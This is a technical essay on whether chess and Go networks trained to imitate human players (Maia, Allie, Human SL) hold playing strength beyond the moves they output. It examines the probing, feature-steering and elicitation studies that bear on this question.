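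Averaging works only if the players' mistakes differ. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in this way. As evidence, they measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Moves were most varied in the records capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500.

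This only weakly supports their explanation, because positions that common come mostly from openings and endgames, and players can vary between good moves as well as between mistakes. The 1500 network may also have reached its own limit. A fairly small network that plays without the board as input might not get past about 1500 whatever data it is trained on, which would produce the same three results.

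### Other ways to surpass the sources

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this averaging effect *skill denoising* and distinguish it from two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources. They tested all three by training a GPT-2 language model on short texts that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world.

In the denoising test, each expert had random false beliefs about whatever it didn't know. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. The experts' false answers were spread out, so the true one was usually the most common even though most experts got it wrong. When it sampled at temperature 1, the model did little better than a single expert.

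*Skill selection* relies on experts contributing more where they know more. Take two chess players, one of whom is always right in sharp openings and always wrong in endgames, while the other is the reverse. If the two kinds of position are equally common, each player is right half the time. But suppose that each supplies 90% of the recorded moves in the positions they understand. A model that samples from the average will then be right 90% of the time, even at temperature 1. For two experts *a* and *b*, surpassing both this way requires

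E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

where *r* is how well each expert does on an input and *g* is the probability that the expert supplied it. The proof that sampling can't surpass the best player excluded this case by assuming that everyone is equally likely to have supplied each move. Real chess players partly choose their positions, since people who have studied an opening play it more often, so game records may allow some selection of this kind.

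In *skill generalization*, a model combines what different experts know to handle a case that none of them could handle alone. Abreu and colleagues used questions that required one fact from each of two experts. The chess equivalent would be finding a combination that uses a tactic one group of players knows to reach an endgame that only another group knows is winning.

Generalization would most strongly support the idea that a predictor has more ability than the players it predicts, but *Transcendence* studied only denoising and says its results are not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert can't. Abreu and colleagues add that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, so even denoising may fail on real data.

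### Why sampled moves lose games

If Human SL's probabilities were perfect, sampling from them would give moves of the same average quality as the players' in every position. Hsueh and Ikeda suggest that Human SL lost most of its games because it has not learned the probabilities perfectly and because one terrible move can decide a game. Jacob and colleagues also mention occasional blunders as a reason imitation may fall short of expert strength.

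Suppose that in every position a network gives a combined probability of 0.5% to disastrous moves that no player of the relevant rank would make. In a chess game of 40 moves per side, the chance that it makes at least one of them is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18%

In a Go game of 120 moves per side, the chance is 45%.

This fault barely raises log loss. If the bad moves never appear in the records, putting 0.5% of the probability on them adds −ln 0.995, or 0.005 nats per move. That is less than half a percent of the 1.39 nats that Maia-2 averages for players rated over 2000. A predictor can therefore be very close to the lowest possible log loss and still blunder in almost half of its Go games.

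Hsueh and Ikeda found that lowering the temperature slightly was enough to correct the weakness. Human SL won about half of 100 games at temperatures of about 0.83 for 8 kyu, 0.95 for 3 kyu and 0.83 for 2 dan. For this test they had also adjusted the probabilities to favour moves near the opponent's last one. With 100 games, the margin of error on the win rate is about ten percentage points either way.

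At temperature 0.83, probabilities of 60%, 39.9% and 0.1% become 62%, 38% and 0.03%. The two common moves hardly change, while the rare one becomes less than a third as likely. This suggests that rare bad moves cause much of the weakness, although this temperature also slightly favours the most likely move in every position. CSSLab's *Maia-3*, the published code for running that network, has a more direct remedy in its TopP setting, which excludes the least likely moves before sampling.

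One strange move can also lead to others, because it creates a position unlike those in the records. Zhang and colleagues found that Allie's first choice was legal in every position they tested from human games. In games made of random moves, it was legal only 96.6% of the time when the king was in check. Random games are a much harsher test than a single odd move, but they show that a network can choose illegal moves in unfamiliar positions.

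Sampling doesn't always produce play below the intended level. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. When Allie was set to its opponent's rating and sampled its moves, it was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100. Chess games have fewer moves than Go games, which leaves fewer chances for a disastrous move. Human blitz players also lose games by running out of time, which may offset some of the program's blunders.

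Human SL may be especially weak at predicting beginners. In *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a discussion on the Online Go forum, a player who had taken up Go a few months earlier reported routinely beating Human SL at settings as high as 10 kyu. The player estimated their own rank at 18 to 20 kyu. Another user suggested that the network had learned from too few games at such low ranks and had to extrapolate. Neither user tested this, but it fits the explanation that imperfect learning is part of the problem.

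### From beginners to masters

In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues say that every Maia network plays above the level of the players whose games it was trained on. They compare playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Hsueh and Ikeda infer from the published code that Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely. Averaging should help when moves are chosen this way.

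The networks' ratings support the claim for Maia 1100 but not for Maia 1900. Lichess has listed Maia 1100 with a blitz rating of 1446, about 300 points above the middle of the rating band it learned from. It has listed Maia 1900 at 1686, more than 250 points below the middle of its band. The networks' ratings were only 240 points apart, although the two groups of players they learned from were 800 points apart.

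Maia 1100 has also had a rapid rating of 1642 on Lichess, and *ChessArena* (2025), a set of chess tests for language models, puts its strength on human servers at about 1600. Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play, so blitz ratings are best compared with each other. Ratings also change over time, and people who choose to play a program may not be typical of the whole pool. A program that moves almost instantly also has an advantage in fast games, but this should raise both networks' ratings, so it can't explain why Maia 1900 falls short.

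Jacob and colleagues describe the same pattern across the Maia networks. From one training band to the next, the networks' strength rises by much less than the players' does. They found that Maia 1900 played clearly below the level of the players it was trained on in every format except bullet, the fastest. Bullet players have almost no time to calculate and have to rely on intuition, and the network also picks its moves without calculating ahead.

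Allie's games against people extend the comparison to much stronger opponents. The table gives performance ratings, which estimate a program's strength from its score and its opponents' ratings.

| Program | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia network nearest the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, predicting players of the opponent's rating, sampled | 1134 | 2136 |
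| Allie, predicting 2500-rated players, most likely move | 1799 | 2260 |

Against players rated above 2400, Allie scored 11.1% when it sampled moves from its predictions, and Maia scored 12.5%. Always playing the most likely move made Allie stronger, but it still lost three quarters of its games against this group. Two versions of Allie added tree search, and only the one that searched longer where it predicted a person would think longer played about as well as 2500-rated players.

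The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Maia's 12.5% came from its 1900 network, the closest it has to such opponents. That network has a Lichess rating of 1686, and the rating formula predicts a score of less than 2% for a program at that level. The higher score may reflect strong players experimenting against a program or running out of time in winning positions. Even so, every version without search remained at least 200 rating points below those players.

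### Why the advantage reverses

A perfect predictor would not necessarily show this reversal. The move it rated most likely would be the one strong players choose most often, which is usually a good move. Maia 1900 and Allie play worse than the strong players they imitate because they mispredict those players' moves in ways that lose games.

In the earlier sacrifice example, strong players make the right decision in 87.5% of the positions. A network that can't tell whether the sacrifice works assigns it a 42.5% probability in every position, so its most likely move is always to decline, which is right only half the time. The averaging that removes random mistakes removes the players' skill in this case.

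The weak players in that example can't tell either, and they too are right in only half the positions. A network that always declines does as well as they do in these positions, and it does better wherever their mistakes differ from one another. Monroe and colleagues' inference that chance plays a larger part in weak players' moves also suggests this advantage, because averaging can remove more errors when play is inconsistent.

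KataGo's comparison of Human SL to a top player's first instinct, before any reading, helps locate the turning point. An instinct learned from strong players can be very good. In one example in the release notes, the network's most likely move for a 9-dan player was to strike a specific weak point, and analysis confirmed that this was among the best moves. But strong players also check their first instinct and reject it when it is wrong.

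In Go the turning point seems to lie above the ranks that Hsueh and Ikeda tested, since playing the most likely move still won 96% of games at 2 dan. It probably lies below the top level. Jacob and colleagues report that, as of 2021, Go programs that only imitated people had not exceeded a middling expert level on various servers, even though they had learned from the games of top experts and masters.

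Carlson found the same limit by measuring how well the network predicts moves. Adding search to Human SL made no clear difference to its log loss on the moves of strong amateurs, even those at 7 dan and above. For professionals, search lowered the loss by about 2%, both in games from 2014 and 2015, before superhuman Go programs, and in games from 2025. Even before such programs existed, professionals were therefore choosing moves by calculation that the network did not capture without search.

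### What is known about Maia-3

Maia-3 may play strong human chess better than the older predictors, because its largest gains in accuracy come at high ratings. Monroe and colleagues report that it predicts very strong players' moves up to five percentage points more accurately than the best earlier network without search. They take this as a sign that one approach can achieve both human-like play and mastery. However, they measured only how well Maia-3 predicts moves, not how strongly it plays.

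The ratings in the paper belong to Leela networks that have the same design as Maia-3 but learned from engine games. In a tournament between programs, one of these networks reached 2374 by playing its most likely move without search, and 2466 by comparing its value estimates after every legal move. A network of this design can therefore play well without looking ahead move by move. But that network is more than twice the size of Maia-3 and learned from far better play, so its ratings can't be used as estimates of Maia-3's.

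There are reasons to expect Maia-3 to play worse than the strongest players as well. Its training groups together all games with an average rating above 2600, and Carlson found its rating input unreliable above that rating. In his tests on players rated above 2800, an engine's evaluations improved predictions most in positions where Maia-3's first choice lost to a tactic and the player avoided it, lowering log loss there by 41%. A program that played Maia-3's most likely move would have made the mistake in those positions.

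Even for players rated above 3000, the move played was among the sixteen moves Maia-3 rated most likely 99.7% of the time. Most positions have more than sixteen legal moves, so this shows that Maia-3 has learned something about which moves strong players consider, but much of those players' strength lies in choosing correctly among them.

### From good prediction to strong play

Hsueh and Ikeda's adjustment for the distance between moves directly tests whether a better predictor is a stronger player. People often reply near the opponent's last move, especially at lower ranks, and Human SL did so less often than people do. Giving nearby moves more weight raised its prediction accuracy from 46.6% to 51.8% for 7-kyu players and from 49.7% to 53.4% for 3-dan players.

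Human SL's play didn't improve. When it sampled its moves, its win rates against the three programs were 31%, 37% and 29%, close to the original figures. When it took the most likely move, they were 76%, 94% and 84%. The first two are within the margin of error of the original figures, but the fall from 96% to 84% at 2 dan is probably real. Human SL had learned more about people's habits, including some bad ones.

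Better prediction doesn't imply better play, and a strong result in games doesn't show that the network knows more than the players it learned from. In the 60/40 example, the winning program always plays a move that most of the players found. The strength gained by taking the most likely move instead of sampling is latent in the sense that sampled play hides it, but averaging can explain the gain without any knowledge that was missing from the records.

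Weak play is also poor evidence that a move predictor lacks strength. The network might judge a position correctly but give the best move a low probability because people seldom choose it. Studying its internal calculations could then reveal strength that its moves don't show.

Allie shows more directly that a predictor imitating weak players can be capable of much stronger play. Against 1100-rated opponents, the network performed at 1134 when it imitated players of that level and at 1799 when it used the same weights to choose the most likely move for a 2500-rated player. The second figure corresponds to a score of about 98%, so the true difference could be larger. Zhang and colleagues changed both the rating input and the method of choosing moves, so the effect of each is unknown. Allie had also learned from the games of much stronger players, not just those rated 1100.

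## Strength inside the model that its moves do not show

Allie's games don't show what a network calculates when its rating input is set to a weak player's rating. To find out, researchers examine and alter the network's internal state, the numbers it computes between receiving the position and producing the move probabilities.

### What counts as latent strength

Latent strength is ability to find better moves that is present in a model but does not show in the moves it gives. Testing for it requires a measure of ability that applies both to a model's outputs and to its internal state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed one for facts stored in language models. They ask how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one. For chess, let S(m) be any score for move *m* computed from the model. Then

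K(S) = share of pairs (good move, bad move) in which S(good) > S(bad)

averaged over positions. Random scores get 0.5 and perfect ones get 1.

Suppose a position has two good moves, A and B, and three bad ones, C, D and E. A model predicting weak players gives C 50%, A 30%, D 10%, B 6% and E 4%. These probabilities correctly rank the good move above the bad one in three of the six good-bad pairs, so K is 0.5. If a score read from the model's internal state ranks the moves A, C, B, D, E, it gets five pairs right and K is 0.83.

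Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when an internal score has a clearly higher K than every score based on its output probabilities. They tested three language models on about 1,700 questions, and the internal score beat the best output score by an average of 40% in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

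For a move predictor, the result of this comparison depends on which outputs count. A model has latent strength *at a rating input* if an internal score beats everything the model outputs at that input. It has latent strength *as a whole* only if an internal score beats all its outputs, including its value estimates, at every rating input. The argument that a predictor may be stronger than any of its players requires latent strength as a whole. If a network predicts good moves at 2000 and bad ones at 1100, its outputs at 2000 already show the strength missing from its outputs at 1100.

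The method of reading the internal state also has to be simple. A researcher could decode the position from any network that stores where the pieces are and give it to Stockfish, which would find an excellent move, but the skill would be Stockfish's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) raises a related problem for language models. A model's internal state contains information specific to that model, but also information about the question that any model reading it could provide. In chess, every fact about a position follows from the board, so researchers need a comparison, such as applying the same method to a network with random weights.

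A bad first choice does not by itself show that a model has hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small language model that answered YES to every question and so scored exactly 50%. The strength of its preference for YES still indicated the correct answer, so anyone with access to the output scores could recover it, and the paper does not count such knowledge as hidden. Similarly, a move predictor might give a sacrifice a 25% probability when it works and 5% when it fails. The same other move might be most likely in both cases, but the probability of the sacrifice would still indicate whether it works.

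### Positions where the rating input changes the move

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, November 2026) compared two explanations for a network's weak moves. The missing-knowledge explanation is that a low rating input makes the network represent less of what matters in the position, such as an attack on a knight. An exact copy of a weak player, the standard objection to premise 3, would presumably lack this knowledge too. The unused-knowledge explanation is that the network represents the attack just as well, but the attack has less influence on the predicted move.

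They studied Maia-2, whose design suits the question. A convolutional network first processes the board without receiving the ratings. Two transformer blocks follow, and the ratings affect only their attention, the operation that controls how much each part of the internal state draws on the others. A final output layer uses the same weights at every rating to convert the resulting 1,024 numbers into a score for every move.

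Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all eleven rating inputs, with both players set to the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions in which its most likely move was wrong at low inputs, then changed to Stockfish's choice and stayed there at all higher inputs. The study used the 1.15 million of these in which the move predicted at the lowest input was a blunder that reduced winning chances by more than 10 percentage points.

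They chose these positions because the effect is strong in them, so the positions are not typical. Tang and colleagues had found that Maia-2 makes a lasting switch from a wrong move to the best one in around 22% of positions. If that share also holds in the newer data, about one position in nine would meet both conditions.

### What linear probes find in Maia-2

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property of a position from a network's internal state. If **z** is that state, the probe gives each number in it a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

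p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

Researchers train only the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and leave the network unchanged. The probe only computes a weighted sum, so it can do little chess analysis. If it detects forks reliably, the network probably does most of the computation needed to combine the pieces' locations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to show when during training, and where in the network, human chess concepts appear in AlphaZero.

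Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 for 172 concepts, each of which a fixed rule can check on the current board. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, exposed kings and control of open files. The concepts are relevant to the mistakes, because in 93.6% of the positions at least one of them describes something that the later choice deals with and the move predicted at low ratings does not.

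Each combination of concept, transformer block and rating input had its own probe, 3,784 in all. Half the examples for each probe contained the concept, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy on new positions was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy hardly changed with the rating input. For a single concept, the typical standard deviation across rating inputs was 0.57 percentage points.

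Training a separate probe for each rating could hide a change in how the network represents a concept, since each probe would be fitted to its own rating. So Jiao and colleagues also tested probes trained at one rating input on internal states from another. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, which means the network represents the concepts in much the same way across ratings.

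This is good evidence against the missing-knowledge explanation for these concepts, but Maia-2's design makes the result less surprising. Its convolutional network produces the same output whatever the rating input. The transformer blocks add to that output rather than replace it, so concepts the convolutional network has computed should tend to survive. A network that used the rating from the start might not preserve them as well.

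Maia-2 also loses some information about a position when the rating input is low. Tang and colleagues (2024) used probes to recover Stockfish's overall evaluation of middlegame positions from the network. After the ratings had entered the network, the probes did this better at high ratings than at low ones, but they identified simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops, about equally well at both. Judging who stands better requires weighing many such facts, so a low rating may degrade that judgement while leaving the facts intact.

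Tang and colleagues also found that the evaluation was easier to recover before the ratings entered the network than afterwards, and suggest that the later part of the network may be adjusting for human imperfection. If so, Maia-2 would have latent strength at a low rating input, because its earlier layers would contain a better evaluation of the position than its final state shows.

Another probing study, *Identifying Concepts Used by Human-Like Neural Network Chess Engines*, found that many concepts were easier to detect in networks trained to emulate higher levels of human play. When each level has its own network, as with the original Maia, a network for weak players may never have learned some concepts. Jiao and colleagues avoid that possibility by using one network and changing only an input.

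Even perfect probes would not measure playing strength, because a network can represent every fork on the board without choosing good moves. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its strong play. A strong network can therefore rely on information that probes for human concepts miss.

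### Recovering better moves

To test whether Maia-2 could use what the probes had found, Jiao and colleagues retrained only its output layer, which holds 8.2% of its parameters. They trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using positions in which the best move dealt with the concept and the move predicted at the lowest rating input ignored it. The layers learned to give the best move at every rating input.

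They also tried feature steering, which changes the internal state directly and leaves the output layer unchanged. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrote the internal state as a combination of a few *features* from a set of 16,384. They found the features most closely associated with each concept, multiplied their values by 2 to 20, converted the result back into an internal state and let Maia-2 finish its calculation. As a control, they amplified random features in the same way.

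The table gives the share of new positions in which each version's first choice was the best move.

| Rating input | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
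| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Jiao and colleagues selected positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at the lowest of the eleven rating inputs and right at the highest, which explains the wide range in the unmodified column. The highest input, for players rated 2000 and above, is not in the table. The bottom band covers two inputs, and Maia-2 is always wrong at the first, so all of the band's 14.4% comes from the second.

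Retraining also improved the moves by other measures. At the rating inputs where Maia-2 had originally chosen a wrong move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%, and the average loss of winning chances fell from 15.0 to 2.6 percentage points.

The new layers might have done this by fitting quirks of the internal states at low ratings, so Jiao and colleagues trained another set using only states from the highest rating input. In the lowest band, these layers still chose the best move 80.0% of the time, nearly as often as the layers trained at every input. This seems to favour the unused-knowledge explanation, leaving aside whether retraining draws out ability or adds it.

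### How much latent strength the experiment shows

The experiment can't reveal strength above Maia-2's highest setting, because every target was a move that Maia-2 ranks first at that setting. Raising the rating input would have produced the same moves. The results are therefore evidence of latent strength at low rating inputs, but not in the model as a whole.

To look for strength above the top setting, researchers would need positions in which Maia-2's first choice is wrong at all eleven settings. They could train a simple method to find the best move from Maia-2's internal state in some of these positions, then test it on the others. The method would have to beat Maia-2's own probabilities and value estimates, as well as the same method applied to a network with random weights.

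Even the claim about low rating inputs needs some care, because the choice of positions gave each retrained layer information about which concept mattered, and the network would not have that information in a real game. One layer, for example, was retrained for an enemy piece on e5 with too few defenders. In all its training and test positions, the best move deals with that piece, often by capturing it. The layer includes a constant for every move, so it could score well by raising the constants for moves that land on e5, without using the internal state.

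This shortcut would also explain why the layers did badly outside their own concept. On positions selected for other concepts, the layers chose the best move less often than the unmodified network did, except in the lowest band. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses knowledge in a way specific to each concept, but a layer that always favoured captures on e5 would fail in the same way. Such a layer would also work equally well at high and low rating inputs, so the 80.0% result doesn't rule out the shortcut. Training a single layer on all 71 concepts at once would be a more demanding test.

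Feature steering recovered less, but it is better evidence that Maia-2 had relevant information and gave it too little weight for strong play. The original output layer stayed in place, so the improvement had to come through Maia-2's own way of turning internal states into moves. Multiplying a feature that is at zero leaves it at zero, so steering could only strengthen signals already present at the low rating input. Jiao and colleagues chose which features to amplify, and by how much, according to what worked best on the training positions, and accuracy rose to 42.7%. Random features tuned by the same procedure raised it only to 16.3%.

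Some of the apparent recovery may come from counting only the model's first choices. In a mate-in-one puzzle from Tang and colleagues, Maia-2 gives the mating move a probability of 22% at a rating of 1100 and 45% at 1900, and the mate is its first choice from 1500 upwards. Best-move accuracy would mark the model wrong below 1500 and right from there up, although the probability changes gradually. By Gekhman and colleagues' standard, the part of the strength that shows in the probabilities isn't hidden.

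The 172 concepts also describe only the current board, so none of them would identify the detail several moves deep on which the sacrifice in the earlier example depended. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to later work. Their results show that Maia-2 can detect an attacked knight while predicting that a beginner will ignore it, which takes much less skill than seeing that a long attack succeeds.

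### Deeper computation at higher ratings

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined how the rating input affects a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are units that pass information between squares. Litman removed one head at a time and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. If |Δ| is the size of that change for a head in layer ℓ, the average depth of the computation is

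C = Σ ℓ·|Δ| / Σ |Δ|

where both sums run over all 128 heads. Suppose that the effects of the heads in layer 2 add up to 3 and those in layer 6 add up to 1. Then C = (2×3 + 6×1)/4 = 3. If the effects in layer 6 grow to 3 while those in layer 2 stay the same, C rises to 4.

The first tests used forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. The depth increased at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces, and more than half of the increase came below a rating of 1200. For knight forks, one head in an early layer had about the same effect at every rating, while the effects of two heads in later layers grew four- to eightfold.

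The direction was a surprise because Litman had predicted in an earlier post, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, that tactics would appear in earlier layers as the rating rose.

Other measurements are evidence against the idea that the network looks further ahead when it predicts stronger players. As the rating rose, the scores of blunders also came to depend on layers 0.21 to 0.32 deeper, even though the blunders became less likely. In chess puzzles, the scores of solutions that mate in three moves shifted no more than those of solutions that mate in one. These shifts were measured relative to the network's best other move. The extra shift for sacrifices was indistinguishable from zero.

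Litman's results are compatible with those of Jiao and colleagues because the two methods measure different things. Probes test whether information about a concept is present, while removing a head measures how much its output affects the score of a move. The findings would both hold if the network detected a fork equally well at every rating but used later heads more when predicting strong players. In the main fork test, the fork was the network's first choice at every rating input, so the shift can't come from finding the fork at some ratings and missing it at others.

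The growing effect of the later heads also fits either explanation of weak moves. At a rating of 700, a head that specialises in knight forks may fail to detect the fork, or it may detect the fork but have little influence on the move. Probing Maia-3 for forks after each layer, at each rating, would help distinguish these explanations.

Maia-3 also differs from Maia-2 in design, so it may not give the same flat probe results. Monroe and colleagues attach the rating vectors to all 64 squares at the input, so every layer of Maia-3 can process the board differently at different ratings. If its probe accuracy still stayed level across ratings, that would be stronger evidence for the unused-knowledge explanation than the Maia-2 result, because an important part of Maia-2 never receives the rating.

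### A network that estimates the players' strength

Players' ratings can influence a predictor's moves even when the predictor isn't given them. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as plain move lists. The networks were not given the board, the rules or the ratings.

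Linear probes could still recover the board from the larger network, which has 50 million parameters, identifying the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for a network of the same design with random weights. Other probes distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% with random weights, so probes could evidently read a good part of the players' level from the move list without training the network.

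Karvonen then changed the internal state to check whether the network uses this information. In one test, he removed a piece from the network's internal board without altering the move list. Of the moves the network then chose, 92.0% were legal on the changed board, compared with 40.5% when he left the internal state alone. The information the probes detected therefore affects which moves the network chooses, which probe accuracy alone can't establish.

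For playing strength, he averaged the network's internal states from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding a small multiple of this difference to the internal states should make the network predict stronger players' moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict weaker players' moves. The table shows the larger network's score against Stockfish's weakest level, rated around 1300, over 5,000 games per entry.

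| Start of the game | Difference subtracted | No change | Difference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

By the rating formula, adding the difference raised the network's strength by about 230 points in games with a random opening. Karvonen's explanation is that the network treats random moves as a sign of weak players and then predicts weak play. His rating probe supports this, since it classified 99.4% of such games as between weak players. A predictor that weighs up different kinds of player, like the ideal predictor described earlier, should react this way.

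The random openings hid some of the network's strength, and changing its internal state restored part of it. This doesn't show the network playing above its usual level, because the 43.2% is still well below the 69.6% it scored from the normal starting position. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since random moves may also lead to positions that are hard to play.

From the normal starting position, adding the difference gained only about 23 rating points, and about 36 for the smaller network. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, which may slightly overstate the gains. He suggests there was little room for improvement because the average player in the training games was rated 1690, above the networks' level. Playing below its ability would rarely help a network predict players stronger than itself.

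## Whether stronger play is drawn out of the model or added to it

Karvonen improved his network's play by adding the same small change to its internal state in every position. Because the change is always the same, it can't indicate which move is good in a particular position. His method is therefore elicitation, which means getting a model to use ability it already has. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Europe's Go champion. Adding a search that could play out many thousands of games before each move raised the rating of a human-trained network by about 900 points. This gain is harder to classify because the search can itself identify good moves.

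### A test for elicitation

One way to tell elicitation from teaching is to measure how much outside information and extra computation a method adds. Information about good moves can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Telling a network which of 32 equally likely moves an engine prefers supplies 5 bits, and the result of a game that cannot end in a draw supplies at most 1. Extra computation can be measured in passes through the network per move.

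| Method | New information about good moves | Network passes per move |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating input | None | 1 |
| Move with the best value estimate | Only the rules of the game | One per legal move, about 35 in chess |
| Tree search with the same network | Only the rules of the game | From dozens to many thousands |
| Further training on wins | At most 1 bit per game | 1 |
| Training on an engine's choices | Several bits per position | 1 |

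Choosing a setting by trial also adds a little information. A researcher who tries eleven rating inputs and keeps the one that wins most learns at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, from the trial games, which is far too little to teach chess.

The other part of the test is a control, in which the researcher applies the same method to a model that never learned to play well and measures how strong it becomes. If the control ends up just as strong, the method supplied the strength. If the method adds 300 rating points to the model and 20 to the control, most of the gain depended on something the model had already learned. A network with random weights is a poor control for methods that involve training, because any network that has already learned how the pieces move will improve faster. A network trained on random legal moves would be better, since it would have learned the rules but not which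 moves are good.

Playing at a low temperature easily meets the first part of the test. The retrained output layers in Maia-2 are a doubtful case, because their training supplied the best move in every example. Feature steering is a clearer case.

### Rating inputs above any human's

The rating input is easy to raise, and Maia-3 accepts values up to 5000, although the best human players are rated near 3000. The model interpolates linearly between two rating vectors, so an input of 3000 gives 60% weight to the vector for 5000. That weight rises to 80% at 4000 and 100% at 5000, but there are no human games at those ratings to train on. Because the rest of the network isn't linear, its playing strength at those inputs could keep rising, level off or collapse.

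Maia Chess, the project's website, offers levels only from 600 to 2600. All training games above 2600 fall into a single group, which gets no more weight than any 100-point band below it, so training does little to make the network distinguish between those ratings. Carlson checked the effect on three positions by raising both players' ratings from 2400 to 3200. Between 2600 and 3200, 5% to 10% of the probability shifted to other moves in an opening position and an endgame position. In a middlegame position, 39% shifted, and the probability of the most likely move fell from 65% to 27%. Three positions are very few, and Carlson didn't measure whether the new predictions were better moves, but a shift as large as the middlegame one doesn't look like a steady increase in skill.

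Engines may have chosen the moves in some of the high-rated games. In unfiltered Lichess data, Carlson found that registered bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules, mostly for cheating, made 59% to 77% of the moves at ratings of 2900 to 3000, and 76% to 98% above 3000. Unless Maia-3's designers removed such accounts, part of what it learned about top ratings came from engines. Strong play drawn out at those settings would then be little evidence of what a model can learn from human records.

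Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, measured how well Maia-3 plays with both rating inputs set to 2800. It always chose its most likely move and scored about 83% in 1,000 games against a version of Stockfish limited to a rating of 2000, which gives it an estimated rating of 2271. Badanin didn't test lower inputs, so the result doesn't show whether 2800 works better than 2500. A rating based on one engine opponent can also mislead. The same method rated Maia-2 76 points below a small network trained on players rated up to 1500, but Badanin's own base model scored 65% against Maia-2 and 87% against the small network, which suggests that Maia-2 is stronger.

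Nobody appears to have published Maia-3's results at rating inputs of 3500 or 5000, although a few thousand games would be enough to measure them. Litman stopped at 2500, where the rating's effect inside the model was already levelling off. In one series of fork tests, the average depth of the computation rose by 0.28 layers between inputs of 700 and 1100, but by only 0.05 between 2000 and 2500. Maia-2 can't be tested this way because its top category covers every rating from 2000 upwards, as *Playing Dumb* explains.

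Two systems from 2026 take written instructions instead of a number. One of them, Siu and Istead's UniMaia, uses text prompts to adjust a Leela network whose own weights stay fixed. Leela learned from self-play, so any strength a prompt brings out of UniMaia did not come from human records. UniMaia's training data included no ratings below 600, and when a prompt gives a rating far below that, its play becomes stronger again. Siu and Istead think the fixed Leela network regains its influence there.

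Badanin's CHSM8 is closer to the case in question, because it learned chess only from human games. Badanin first trained it on 1.07 billion Lichess games between players rated at least 1800, then on games paired with descriptions of the playing style. Prompts such as "castle queenside" change its play a great deal, but requests for strong or weak play have no clear effect. An earlier version was rated between 1765 and 1836 with eight prompts asking for strong play, between 1778 and 1839 with eight asking for weak play, and 1828 with no prompt. The prompt "play badly on purpose" did not change the final version's strength.

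Badanin's explanation is that every description in the training data belonged to a game by strong players, so the network never learned to connect words about strength with differences in play. Prompts that name specific bad habits do work. Telling the final version to move instantly and ignore every threat lowered its rating from 1794 to 1605. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden strength, because the model may not have learned what the words mean.

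### Choosing the move with the best value estimate

Move probabilities leave out how well a move scores. In the earlier example, only 5% of players push the pawn, although the push scores 60% and the alternatives score 50%. A program that plays the most likely move never pushes the pawn. A program that goes by value tries each legal move, gets the network's value estimate for the resulting position, and plays

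m* = the move with the highest V(position after m)

where V is the estimate from the mover's point of view. If V is accurate, this program pushes the pawn every time. The method needs only the rules and about 35 passes, so any gain on a network trained only on human games would come from knowledge of results that its most likely moves had left out.

Choosing by value also has a weakness, because the program tends to pick the moves whose value the network overestimates most. Suppose all 35 legal moves are equally good, and the error in each estimate is independent, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest estimate will then be about four points too high on average. People also hardly ever play many of the legal moves, so the network has had little training on the positions they lead to.

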